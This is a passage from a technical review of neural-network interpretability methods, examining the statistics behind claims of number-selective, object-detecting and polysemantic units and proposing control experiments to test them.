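Even with equal crops, Q and D would favour units that respond to objects. Suppose a layer 3 channel responds to fur, and its 50 patches come from 40 kinds of animal. Most classes have a single patch, so there is little evidence of whether clusters match classes, and Q̂ stays near 0.5. A layer 4 channel that responds to five breeds of dog has about ten patches from each, so even a modest match gives a high Q̂. Calibration sets the chance level of both channels to 0.5 but doesn't make the test equally sensitive for both. The vocabulary for D also favours objects, since it consists mostly of class names.

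Gupta and Kumar's descriptions fit this explanation. Their top-scoring channels in layer 3 respond to features such as fur, stripes and latticework, and those in layer 4 to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. The layer 4 features are more like objects, but a channel in layer 4 doesn't necessarily have more features than one in layer 3.

Two checks would help separate these explanations. A researcher could score both layers with crops of the same size, one per photograph, and could also score both layers of an untrained ResNet-50. If layer 4 still did better in the untrained network, learned concepts would not be needed to explain the trend.

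### Number-selective units

Some neurons in monkeys respond most strongly to a particular number of items, whatever the items look like. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) looked for similar units in a convolutional network that they had trained only to classify objects in photographs.

They showed the trained network 336 pictures of between 1 and 30 dots. The pictures covered 16 different numbers in three sets, with seven pictures for each combination of number and set, a sample size taken from monkey experiments. In the standard set, all dots had about the same size. In the first control set, the total area and density of the dots stayed the same whatever their number. In the second, the shapes varied, and the outline around the whole group stayed the same for all but the smallest numbers.

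For each unit, Nasr and colleagues ran a two-way analysis of variance, which tests whether the average response differs between numbers, whether it differs between sets, and whether the effect of number differs from set to set (an interaction). They counted a unit as number-selective if the effect of number had a p-value below 0.01 and the other two effects were not significant. Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it, much like the monkey neurons.

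Nasr and colleagues concluded that a sense of number can arise as a by-product of seeing natural images. In *The number sense is an emergent property*, DeWind separately reported a similar result for a network trained on objects.

Each unit here is a single position in a channel. The layer has 768 channels with 49 positions each, and all positions in a channel share the same weights. The 3,601 units could therefore come from as few as 74 channels.

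#### The untrained network

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, ran the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights. In the untrained network, 12.8% of the units counted as number-selective, more than in the trained one. When they tested the trained network with 20 pictures per combination instead of seven, only about 2% of its units did, and with 80 pictures none did.

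They concluded that the original finding was an error caused by testing tens of thousands of units with only 336 pictures. The reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, found this part convincing. The untrained network is strong evidence against the claim that seeing natural images produces these units, but the sample-size explanation is weaker.

Each unit's test uses only that unit's responses, so the size of the network doesn't affect how likely a unit is to pass. If the number of dots had no effect on any unit, about 1% would still pass, or 376 of 37,632. Almost ten times as many passed in the trained network (3,601), and almost thirteen times as many in the untrained network. Most of these units, in both networks, must therefore respond to something about the pictures that changes with the number of dots. False positives would make up about 10% of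 the 3,601, not the 1% that one reviewer wrote was likely, because the 1% rate applies to all units tested.

More pictures wouldn't remove chance results, because the cut-off of 0.01 lets through about 1% of unaffected units whether there are seven pictures per combination or 80. Noise alone would have produced a share of about 1% in both cases, so it explains neither the original 9.6% nor the fall to zero.

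#### Edges as a substitute for number

One thing that changes with number in both the standard set and the first control set is the total length of the dots' edges. In the standard set, a dot has a radius of about 7 pixels and a circumference of 44, so the total grows from 44 pixels for one dot to about 1,320 for 30. In the first control set, n dots share a total area A of 1,200 pixels, which gives a total edge length of

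2 × √(π × A × n)

The total edge length of the dots is about 123 pixels for one dot and 673 for 30, so a unit that responds to edges will respond more to larger numbers of dots in both sets. Such a unit can exist in an untrained network, because filters with random weights can also respond to edges.

This kind of unit is not a number detector, and the analysis of variance can in principle show this. Edge length grows 30-fold in one set and about fivefold in the other, so the unit's response to number should differ between the sets. Random differences in dot position may hide this interaction when there are seven pictures per combination, but with 80 they probably won't, and the unit will fail the criterion.

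The fall to zero therefore supports Zhang and Wu's conclusion that the network has no units for abstract number. The units' responses to the dots were not statistical accidents, but more data showed that these responses also depended on how the dots were drawn.

#### A criterion that gets stricter with more data

The criterion requires two effects to be non-significant, but an effect may be non-significant because the sample is too small to detect it. Suppose a unit responds strongly to number, but the choice of picture set also accounts for 1% of the remaining variation in its responses. With seven pictures per combination, the test would detect this influence about 15% of the time, so the unit would usually pass. With 80 pictures, the test would detect it almost every time, and the unit would fail. Few units in any network or brain are likely to be completely unaffected by how the dots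 look.

Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture on 9,600 pictures to name the number of dots, and it was right on 95.6% of new pictures of the same kind. About 60% of its units were number-selective even with 100 pictures per combination, so units can pass the criterion with a large sample.

Then they made the sizes of the dots vary 50% more than in training. With 100 pictures per combination, the share of number-selective units fell to zero. But the network still named the right number 64.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing among 16 numbers, and it made few errors with one, two or four dots. The network still had information about number, so finding no number-selective units can't show that a network has no sense of number.

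When the NeurIPS reviewers also asked how strongly the units responded to number, Zhang and Wu reported that number accounted for 25% of the variation in the responses of number-selective units with five pictures per combination, and for 8% with 100. Part of this decline comes from how the units were selected. With five pictures, a unit reaches significance only if number accounts for at least roughly 14% of the variation, leaving aside the other two effects. With 100 pictures, less than 1% is enough, so units that respond only weakly to number can enter the average.

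#### Later work on untrained networks

Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, used pictures with zero to four dots. Since all pictures without dots are identical, they added random noise to the responses of the convolutional units. They found that 10.5% of the units in the trained network were number-selective, compared with 16.9% in untrained networks, averaged over 100 sets of random weights.

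| Network | Pictures per combination | Pictures in total | Number-selective units | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects | 7 | 336 | 9.6% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Untrained | 7 | 336 | 12.8% | Zhang and Wu |
| Trained on objects | 20 | 960 | About 2% | Zhang and Wu |
| Trained on objects | 80 | 3,840 | 0 | Zhang and Wu |
| Trained on number | 100 | 4,800 | About 60% | Zhang and Wu |
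| Trained on number, dot sizes more varied | 100 | 4,800 | 0 | Zhang and Wu |
| Trained on objects, zero to four dots | 40 | 600 | 10.5% | Nasr and Nieder |
| Untrained, zero to four dots | 40 | 600 | 16.9% | Nasr and Nieder |

A smaller total number of pictures may explain why the figure was 10.5% with 40 pictures per combination, when Zhang and Wu found only 2% with 20. The power to detect an effect of the picture set depends mainly on this total, which was only 600 because there were 15 combinations instead of Zhang and Wu's 48. The added noise also makes such effects harder to detect.

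The new study confirms that untrained networks have more of these units. Nasr and Nieder argue that training improves the units instead of creating them. Average responses were much more variable in the untrained networks than in the trained ones (a standard error of 0.35, compared with 0.043), and more units preferred the smallest or largest number in the range. This claim about learning is more plausible than the original one, and it concerns the quality of the units' responses, which a count can't measure.

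Other researchers treat the untrained result as a discovery. Kim, Jang and colleagues published *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* in 2021, and a summary by KAIST, a South Korean university, presents it as evidence that innate cognitive functions can arise without learning. An abstract in the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020) describes an untrained AlexNet made by shuffling the weights of a trained one, which preserves their distribution. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* extends the idea to faces. A later article, *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, cites number units in both trained and untrained networks as established findings.

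Zhang and Wu took the result from the untrained network as proof that the method was wrong, whereas Kim and colleagues took it as proof that the units need no training. The result alone can't settle this, because an untrained network is a baseline for measuring what learning adds and gives little evidence about whether a unit's response is real. Telling whether the units represent number or only edges depends on the controls in the pictures, and three picture sets can't rule out everything that changes with number.

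One of the reviewers suggested asking instead whether the layer as a whole can distinguish numbers, however many units take part. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* examines how groups of units represent number in photographs of real scenes. In that study, a trained AlexNet differed from an untrained one, which suggests that experience with images matters for groups of units even if it doesn't increase the count of single units selective for number.

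### Supposed object detectors

A unit can also pass a comparison with chance and still not deserve its label. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several selectivity measures to the same units in AlexNet. They recorded 5,210 units in the network's last three hidden layers, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly.

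One measure, precision, is the largest share of a unit's 60 strongest images that come from a single class. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues had called a unit an object detector if people gave more than 75% of its 60 strongest images the same description, and Gale and colleagues replaced the descriptions with class labels. Another, class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), compares the average activation for one class, μ_A, with the average for all other images, μ_other:

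CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

Precision and CCMAS can both be close to 1 for a unit that misses most of its class. One unit had a precision of 0.98 for monarch butterflies and a CCMAS of 0.92. The 60 images that activated it most strongly included 59 monarchs, but the dataset has 1,241 monarchs, so 95% of them were outside this group. The unit's activation was zero for 72 monarchs.

No comparison with random images would have caught the mistake of inferring from the unit's strongest responses that it detects monarchs in general. Among 60 random photographs from 1,000 classes, the most common class usually appears twice, for a precision of about 0.03. The unit's precision of 0.98 is far higher, and its preference for monarchs is real.

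A high CCMAS is even easier to reach. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. A CCMAS of 0.9 means that the average activation for one class is 19 times the average for everything else. A unit can score just over 0.9 without responding to 90% of monarchs, if it responds equally strongly to the remaining 10% and to only 0.5% of other images.

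#### How many false alarms are too many

Gale and colleagues also chose the threshold for each unit that maximises informedness, which is the share of the class above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. For the monarch unit this was 0.82. They report that over 99% of the images above the threshold were not monarchs.

They call this the false-alarm rate, but their methods section defines that rate as the share of non-monarchs above the threshold, which is very different here. Since 5.8% of monarchs have zero activation, at most 94.2% can be above the threshold. With an informedness of 0.82, at most about 12% of the other images can be above it. The dataset has 720,295 other images, so 12% is over 86,000, compared with fewer than 1,200 monarchs. By this calculation, up to about 99% of the images above the threshold are false alarms, roughly in line with the reported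 figure.

The high share of false alarms is mostly due to monarchs being rare. A detector that responded to 99% of monarch images and only 1% of other images would still have about 7,200 false alarms and 1,230 hits, so 85% of its responses would be wrong. A high share of false alarms at this threshold is therefore weak evidence against a unit, especially since informedness does not depend on how rare the class is.

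A stricter threshold gives better evidence that none of the units Gale and colleagues recorded comes close to separating a class from the rest. They measured the percentage of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than every image from any other class. The highest was 8%, for another unit that prefers monarchs. A single odd photograph among 720,000 could greatly lower this percentage, but the pattern was similar when they allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to come from other classes.

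They also tested whether people can recognise what a unit responds to from synthetic images that activate it strongly. Volunteers looked at 100 such images per unit and decided whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object for 59% of the output units, each of which was trained to respond to one class, but for only 4% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3% in the first fully connected layer after it. The result for the output units shows that the method can succeed, which makes the low figures for the hidden layers more informative.

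#### Bus units in newer networks

Gale and colleagues tested whether newer networks have better detectors by examining units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They took the unit with the highest bus score from each of three networks, one trained on objects and two on places. None of these units reached a precision of 0.75, and at least one had a precision of zero.

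This test is smaller than the one on AlexNet, and its result is less clear. Network Dissection requires only a slight overlap between a unit's active region and the buses in the pictures to label the unit a bus detector. ImageNet gives each photograph a single class, so a street scene with a bus in the background may count as a false alarm even if the unit responds to the bus. Still, it is hard to call a unit a bus detector when none of the images that activate it most strongly contain a bus.

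### Faces in scrambled and blank images

Control images can also expose false positives in the output of a whole model. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, used photographs of objects that look like faces, such as electrical outlets. They had six vision models classify each face-like region as human, animal, cartoon, alien or something else. For each region they made three controls from the same photograph: a piece of background, the region cut into tiles and shuffled, and a patch of the region's average colour.

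LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL called similar shares of 400 regions human, although people had not judged these regions to be human-like. The two models differed sharply on the controls. LLaVA-1.5 called 59% of the regions human, compared with 25% of the shuffled versions and none of the plain patches. Qwen2-VL called 51% of the regions human, but also 59% of the shuffled versions and every plain patch. Qwen2-VL's answers for the original regions are therefore no evidence that it detected a human face in them.

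CLIP ViT-B/32, the model that PSI uses to name its clusters, classified 19% of the regions and 86% of the shuffled versions as human. When Chen and colleagues used four texts per category instead of one, with more concrete descriptions for "something else", it classified 36% of the regions and 22% of the shuffled versions as human. The text that CLIP matches best to a cluster may likewise depend on the wording of the prompts, and a close match doesn't guarantee that the patches show what the text describes.

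## Checking a calibrated score against known answers and interventions

A calibrated score can still mislead if its null doesn't match the question or the code has a bug. Either problem may go unnoticed until a researcher runs the whole procedure on cases with known answers. The simplest such case is data with no structure.

### Data with no structure

When the null hypothesis is true and the null distribution is correct, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of them fall below 0.05. To check the null distribution, a researcher can make 1,000 artificial units without clusters, run the full pipeline on each with fresh null draws, and plot the sorted p-values against evenly spaced ones. The points should follow the diagonal. About 50 p-values should fall below 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 7, so any count from 36 to 64 is unremarkable.

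*Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) uses such a plot to compare tests for a difference between two clusters. Across its simulations, an ordinary test that ignores the clustering rejected a true null hypothesis in 85% to 100% of runs. The corrected test of Chen and Witten requires the data's covariance, and Chen and Gao show that estimating it forces a tradeoff between false positives and power. Their own test avoids the estimate, but it requires more points in the two clusters than there are dimensions. CLIP's embeddings would therefore require more than 512 patches, and PSI has only 50.

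The artificial units shouldn't all come from the same generator as the null. If both are Gaussian clouds with the same covariance, the p-values will be uniformly distributed as long as the code treats units and null draws alike. This check catches bugs, such as keeping the best of four silhouettes for each unit but computing only one for each null draw. It can't show whether a Gaussian cloud is a fair model of a single meaning. Testing that requires other shapes, such as points along an arc, or real photographs of a single class. If random sets of 50 goldfish photographs mostly get p-values near zero, ordinary variety among goldfish is enough to produce a significant result.

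This check would show that PSI's null for S is flawed whichever way Gupta and Kumar rotated the embeddings. If they used a single rotation for the whole set, every p-value would be 1, and if they rotated each patch separately, almost every p-value would be 1/21, the lowest possible.

Gupta and Kumar report that the logarithm of PSI for their null data centres near ln(0.5³), or −2.08, the value for chance on all three components. This follows from the formula regardless of what structure the null removed, because null scores have an average z-score of 0 when their own mean is the reference, and the logistic function turns 0 into 0.5.

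### Units with known meanings

The output layer of a classifier supplies units whose meanings are known, because training pushes each one to respond to a single class. A researcher can use them to build test cases:

1. For a negative case, take the 50 photographs that activate one output unit most, such as the unit for goldfish.
2. For a positive case, pool the 25 strongest photographs for each of two unrelated units, such as goldfish and umbrella.
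3. Run every case through the full pipeline with its own null draws.
4. Count how many negatives and how many positives pass the cut-off.

The share of negatives that pass is the false positive rate, and the share of positives that pass is the method's power. Two hundred classes give 200 negatives and 19,900 pairs, though some pairs are related. Gupta and Kumar don't describe a test of this kind for PSI. Their AUROC compares real channels with null draws, and nobody knows which real channels are polysemantic.

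These cases are easy enough that a method that merely counted classes would get them all right. If all the goldfish unit's photographs show goldfish, Q is 0, so the set can't pass a test that requires all three components. For a harder negative, the researcher could pool ten photographs from each of five dog-breed units, which gives five classes but arguably one meaning. For a harder positive, one class could supply 45 photographs and the other five.

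Pooling also skips the selection of patches. To include that step, the researcher can rescale the activations of two output units to the same mean and spread, then define an artificial unit whose activation is the larger of the two. The pipeline then selects this unit's top patches. The measured power will probably still overestimate the power for hidden units, because CLIP recognises goldfish and umbrellas more easily than the textures and parts that many hidden units respond to.

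#### DPMI

Gupta and Kumar, in *DPMI* (2026), test a newer index against known answers. Their Dirichlet Process Polysemanticity Index fits a mixture of Gaussians without fixing their number in advance. It combines the number of Gaussians found with how much they differ, measured by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs. Unlike a silhouette, the mixture model can return a single Gaussian. But it may need several Gaussians to fit one group with a different shape, such as points spread evenly along a line.

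On a toy benchmark, the index had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the known answers and an AUROC of 0.877, better than seven other measures. The second test used a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, addition that wraps around like hours on a clock. The known answers came from a Fourier analysis, which splits a neuron's response into waves of different frequencies, and the index's correlation with them was only 0.255.

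If scores and right answers are both normally distributed, these correlations mean that the index ranks a random pair of neurons correctly about 78% of the time on the toy benchmark and 59% of the time in the transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. The p-value for the transformer is below 10⁻⁸, but with about 500 neurons, even a correlation this weak produces a p-value that small. The p-value shows that the index contains some information about polysemanticity, but not that it can classify a single neuron.

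The transformer is the more relevant of the two tests, since nobody designed its neurons to suit an index. It may be unfair, though, because waves don't divide inputs into separate groups the way cats and cars do. Either way, a high score on a toy benchmark is weak evidence that an index works on a trained network. Gupta and Kumar also report that language models are more polysemantic than vision models across six architectures, but neither test shows whether the index means the same thing for text and images.

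#### When nobody knows the answer

For most hidden units, human judgments of the top patches are the closest thing to a known answer. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) splits a unit's examples into two clusters, adds up the embeddings in each, and scores how much the directions of the two sums differ. In a user study, this score did better than an alternative based on how much clearer each cluster is than the whole set. But people group images by what they look like, as CLIP largely does, so agreement with people doesn't show that the network makes the same distinction.

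Theory can sometimes supply a constraint instead. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves that the lowest achievable polysemanticity of a sparse autoencoder can't rise when more active features or larger reconstruction errors are allowed. A good measure of polysemanticity should therefore tend to fall as these allowances grow.

The test covered nine common measures, using published autoencoders for the language model Gemma. In one family of autoencoders, the best measure put 35% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% by chance. Scores based on a language model's explanations, the most expensive of the nine, got 89% wrong. However, the proof concerns the best possible autoencoder for each allowance. Trained autoencoders can fall short of it, so a wrong order doesn't establish that the measure is at fault. The test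 also compares whole autoencoders, so it can't check the score of a single unit.

### Testing the description of a unit

A positive result usually ends with a description of the unit, such as "goldfish and school buses", which needs its own check. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) proposed an early automatic check in *CoSy*. A text-to-image model generates images from the description, and the researcher compares the unit's activations on these images with its activations on ordinary photographs. One of the two scores, AUC, is the probability that a generated image activates the unit more than an ordinary photograph does. The other is the difference in mean activation, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on ordinary photographs.

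To validate the scores, Kopf and colleagues tested 50 output units from each of four networks. The true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. The score therefore doesn't reward every description, but random names are easy to reject. A wrong description is more often partly right, such as "goldfish" for a unit that responds equally to goldfish and school buses. If the ordinary photographs cover 1,000 classes evenly, only 0.2% of them show either, so the buses would barely lower the AUC for "goldfish", which would be about 0.999.

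Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used this kind of error to build two tests for any measure of fit between a unit and a concept. The missing-labels test removes the concept label from a random half of the images that have it, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random other images until twice as many images have it, as if the description were too broad. The score should fall in both cases. A measure passes if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units. This must hold both for real units and for simulated ones that match their concept perfectly.

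Five of 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. The table shows three of these and four that failed. The last column comes from a separate test on units with known concepts. A score of 1 there means that every correct description scored higher than every wrong one, and guessing gives nearly 0.

| Measure | Units whose score fell, missing labels | Units whose score fell, extra labels | Known concepts |
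|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUC as used in *CoSy* | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Share of strongest images that show the concept | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |

Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose 100 of 100,000 photographs show goldfish and a unit is active on exactly those 100. Removing half the goldfish labels creates 50 errors, so accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995, a drop too small to count, while intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5.

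People who look through a unit's top patches are estimating the share of its strongest images that show the concept. Making a description too broad never lowers this share, so "animal" does as well as "dog" for a unit that responds only to dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing both the missing-labels and extra-labels tests as necessary but not sufficient. The missing-labels test is more relevant for a unit with two meanings, because a description that covers only one of them is too narrow.

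### How stable the ranking is

A score should also change little when something unrelated to the unit changes, such as the number of patches used to compute it. PSI's rankings from 50 and from 40 patches have a correlation of 0.42. Under the bell-curve assumption, this means that they agree on which of two random channels scores higher about 64% of the time. Of the 205 channels in the top tenth of one ranking, only about 59 would also be in the top tenth of the other, compared with about 20 by chance.

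A channel's rank is therefore weak evidence about that channel. Averages over a whole layer can be much more stable because random errors in 2,048 scores largely cancel, but any bias that affects all the channels remains.

The number of patches may not be the main cause of the disagreement. Gupta and Kumar report a correlation of 0.41 for 30 patches, almost the same as for 40. If the choice of patches caused the disagreement, sharing 40 of 50 patches should help more than sharing 30. Random variation in the 20 null draws and in the starting points of k-means is a likelier cause. Running PSI twice with the same 50 patches and different random seeds would settle this. If those two runs also correlated at only about 0.45, no choice of patches could do much better, and PSI would need more null draws and more k-means starts. Gupta and Kumar list random seeds among their robustness checks but give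 no result for them.

The correlation of 0.21 between D scores from two text encoders is weaker still. At that correlation, between three and four of the 20 highest-scoring channels out of 200 under one encoder would also be in the top 20 under the other, compared with two by chance. Gupta and Kumar conclude that distinctness depends on how the language model divides up concepts. A simpler explanation is that the new text vectors may not have matched the image vectors, since a CLIP text encoder learns its vectors together with one particular image encoder and Gupta and Kumar mention replacing only the text encoder. A fair comparison would replace both encoders and form new clusters.

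#### Resampling the photographs

The image collection is a sample, so another collection might give a different result for the same unit. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measure this variation with the bootstrap. They draw as many images as the collection holds, with replacement, find the best concept for the unit, and repeat this 100 times. They then list the concepts from most to least frequent until the list accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs, and a short list indicates a stable explanation.

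On ResNet-50, Network Dissection was more stable than CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to label units and sometimes chose abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection benefits from using where in the image a unit activates. They also prove a lower limit on the probability that the list contains the right concept, but only if that concept is among the candidates and fits better than every other by a fixed margin. A unit that responds equally to goldfish and school buses has no such concept. Its label may switch between the two from one run to the next, so an unstable label can be a sign of polysemanticity.

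The bootstrap must be changed before it can test a clustering score, because about 37% of the draws repeat an image already in the sample, and exact copies form tight clusters. Drawing half the photographs without replacement avoids this. The researcher can then report the share of these half-samples in which each channel passes the cut-off. A high share doesn't show that the result is correct, since an artefact of CLIP can be just as stable as a real property of the unit.

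### Swapping patches in an image

All the checks so far leave the images as they are. To test whether the content of a cluster actually drives a channel, Gupta and Kumar edited photographs. They chose ten channels with high PSI in layer 4, replaced the patch that activated the channel most, and measured the change in activation. They compared five conditions:

| Condition | What changes in the photograph | Change in activation |
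|---|---|---|
| Aligned | A patch from the same cluster replaces the original | Mean increase of 0.15 |
| Non-aligned | A patch from the channel's other cluster replaces it | Significant decrease |
| Random | A patch from an unrelated unit replaces it | Significant decrease |
| Shuffled position | An aligned patch goes to a random place | About zero at the original position |
| Ablate elsewhere | A different region changes | No similar increase |

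The 0.15 is relative to the channel's typical activation range. The aligned condition differed from all the controls at the 0.05 level in paired t-tests. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the clusters contain features that cause the channel to respond.

This is reasonable for the aligned patches, although ten channels are few. The result for shuffled positions is less informative than they suggest, because a moved patch may activate the channel at its new position, and measuring only the original position would miss this.

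The decrease for non-aligned patches is harder to explain. These patches come from the same 50 that activated the channel most strongly in the whole collection. Patches from either cluster should activate the channel, whether it responds to two things or to one thing that k-means has split in two. Neither account predicts that patches from the other cluster would lower the activation.

One possible explanation is that "lower" only means lower than with the original patch. Suppose the original patch gives an activation of 10, patches from the other cluster give 8, and random patches give 1. Both replacements reduce the activation, but the channel still responds strongly to the other cluster. Gupta and Kumar don't state the size of either decrease in their text. However, aligned patches raised the activation, so the original patches were probably weaker than typical top patches. A non-aligned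 patch would then lower the activation only if the two clusters differ considerably in strength. Swapping patches in both directions would test this, since patches from the stronger cluster should raise the activation in photographs from the weaker one.

The surroundings could also be responsible. The theoretical receptive field in layer 4 is larger than the photograph, so a patch of that size would replace the whole image and leave no other position to test. The patches must therefore be smaller, which leaves much of the original photograph in place. An aligned patch fits its new surroundings, but foliage pasted into a photograph of columns doesn't. The channel may respond to foliage only when more foliage surrounds it, or the mismatch may suppress its response.

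A control that gives both clusters the same surroundings would separate these explanations:

1. Choose patches from both clusters that produced equal activation in their own photographs.
2. Paste each one, at the same size and position, into the same set of unrelated backgrounds.
3. Do the same with patches from unrelated units.
4. Record the channel's highest activation anywhere in the image, instead of the change at one position.

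If patches from both clusters activate the channel clearly more than unrelated patches do, the channel responds to both, and the original decrease came from the surroundings or from a difference in strength. If patches from only one cluster do, the channel's response to the other cluster depended on something outside the patch, so what those patches contain is not a second feature that activates the channel by itself. If patches from neither cluster do, they are too small to contain what the channel responds to, and the experiment needs larger ones.

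The same experiment should include channels with low PSI. If aligned and non-aligned patches affect these channels in the same way as high-PSI channels, the swaps may show what activates a channel, but they don't support using PSI to distinguish polysemantic channels from others.

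## When the clusters are real but the unit has one function

Patch swaps can show that patches from both clusters activate a channel, but not whether they activate it for the same reason. Gupta and Kumar illustrate PSI with two channels from the last stage of ResNet-50. Channel 1680 has a high PSI, and its top patches are about 54% column-like structures and 46% foliage. Channel 1721, which responds to dog faces in various poses, has a low D and therefore a lower PSI.

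Dogs in different poses are easy to accept as one thing because the word "dog" covers them all. No common word covers columns and foliage, but they may still share a feature, such as many narrow upright edges side by side. If channel 1680 responds to such edges wherever they occur, it has one function, and its two clusters are no more evidence of two functions than clusters of different dog poses would be.

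Calibration can't show whether a unit has one function or several. Suppose two units in the same layer select the same 50 patches, one because it responds to both columns and foliage, the other because it responds to upright edges. The patches' embeddings, clusters and class labels are the same for both units, so the units have the same S, Q and D, the same null distributions and the same p-values, however many draws the researcher makes. The units differ only in how they respond to other images, such as a picture of a picket fence.

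### The cat and car unit

Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 has long been the standard example of polysemanticity, because Olah and colleagues found that it responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's co-authors, argues that the field misread this evidence and that the unit detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards, which cat faces and car fronts happen to share.

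According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, Cammarata re-examined the images that activate the unit and its connections to other units. Fox faces, rising flames and jets of water also activate it strongly, while soft, rounded shapes tend to suppress it. 雷峰网's report, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, lists round faces, balls and car wheels among the shapes that suppress it.

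The flames and water jets are the best of this evidence because they resemble neither cats nor cars, whereas a fox looks a lot like a cat. The suppression by wheels is hard to reconcile with a unit that responds to cars in general, although a unit for car fronts might have negative weights for wheels because wheels mostly appear in side views.

It is less clear how well the V distinguishes the images that activate the unit from other photographs. Most photographs contain two edges that meet at an angle, so someone looking for a V will often find one. A stronger test would choose images with a sharp V without looking at the unit's activations, then count how many activate the unit. The explanation should also account for the cat legs.

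The synthetic images showed whiskers, fur and shiny car fronts but no shared feature. According to 雷峰网, Cammarata explained that the optimisation took shortcuts. ImageNet has many cats and dogs with distinctive features, so traces of whiskers and fur ended up in the images. Cammarata's team adjusted the optimisation to stay closer to the way real photographs activate the unit.

This probably gives a better picture of what the unit does with photographs. But optimisation mainly keeps changes that raise the activation, so whiskers probably activate the unit to some extent. A unit that detects a V and has some extra response to cats would fit all the evidence.

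### Groups that come from the dataset

A unit that detects a V may have mostly cats and cars in its top images because most of the sharp V's in the image collection appear in crops of cats and cars. Suppose 2,000 crops in the collection contain a sharp V, and 1,000 of them show cats, 900 show cars and 100 show something else. If the unit responds to all of them equally, only about two or three of its 50 top patches will show neither a cat nor a car. K-means has to assign these to the cat cluster or the car cluster, and a person looking through the patches may dismiss them as noise.

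Cammarata gives a similar explanation for another well-known example. Olah and colleagues had described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog units in the next layer. They interpreted this as superposition, in which a network with too few units stores unrelated features in the same units. This causes little interference as long as the features rarely occur together.

According to 雷峰网, Cammarata's team traced gradients through these units and removed connections. They concluded that the units respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera and pass this signal to later circuits for both cars and dogs. The training data contain far more dogs than cars, so images optimised to activate the units turned into dogs. Cammarata adds that no later unit uses the supposed hidden combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

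### Claims about later networks

Cammarata accepts that the last layer of InceptionV1 is hard to interpret but attributes this to its architecture. With a modernized architecture but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's units were easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, which has residual connections that let signals skip layers. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions a single unit covered many kinds of car, while in the large versions different units covered different kinds.

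In a harder test, Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 雷峰网, a single unit for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two units detected circles. Superposition seems to predict that the 10 units would mix unrelated features instead.

However, this was an early layer, and curves occur in nearly every photograph. Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, so the theory gives little reason to expect it for curves. A better test would be to squeeze a late layer, where units respond to rarer things such as particular objects.

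For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand 2% to 4%. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on the weakest activation counted and on what counts as one function.

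The second condition is important because Cammarata attributes most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one feature and grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but a chain of reasonable steps can connect almost anything, such as cats to jaguars to Jaguar cars. The explanation therefore needs evidence that the neuron developed through these steps. Saved copies of the network from different points in training can provide this evidence, and Cammarata reports having watched neurons grow in this way.

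### Baselines for the essay's judgements

Judging that a unit has one main job can produce false positives, just as a silhouette score can. The summary that opens the essay gives no corresponding percentages for random directions or untrained networks, but it does offer a partial control. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the deep layers still looked messy, so the method doesn't make every layer look clean. The companion paper on language models, by Tigges and colleagues, does include random directions.

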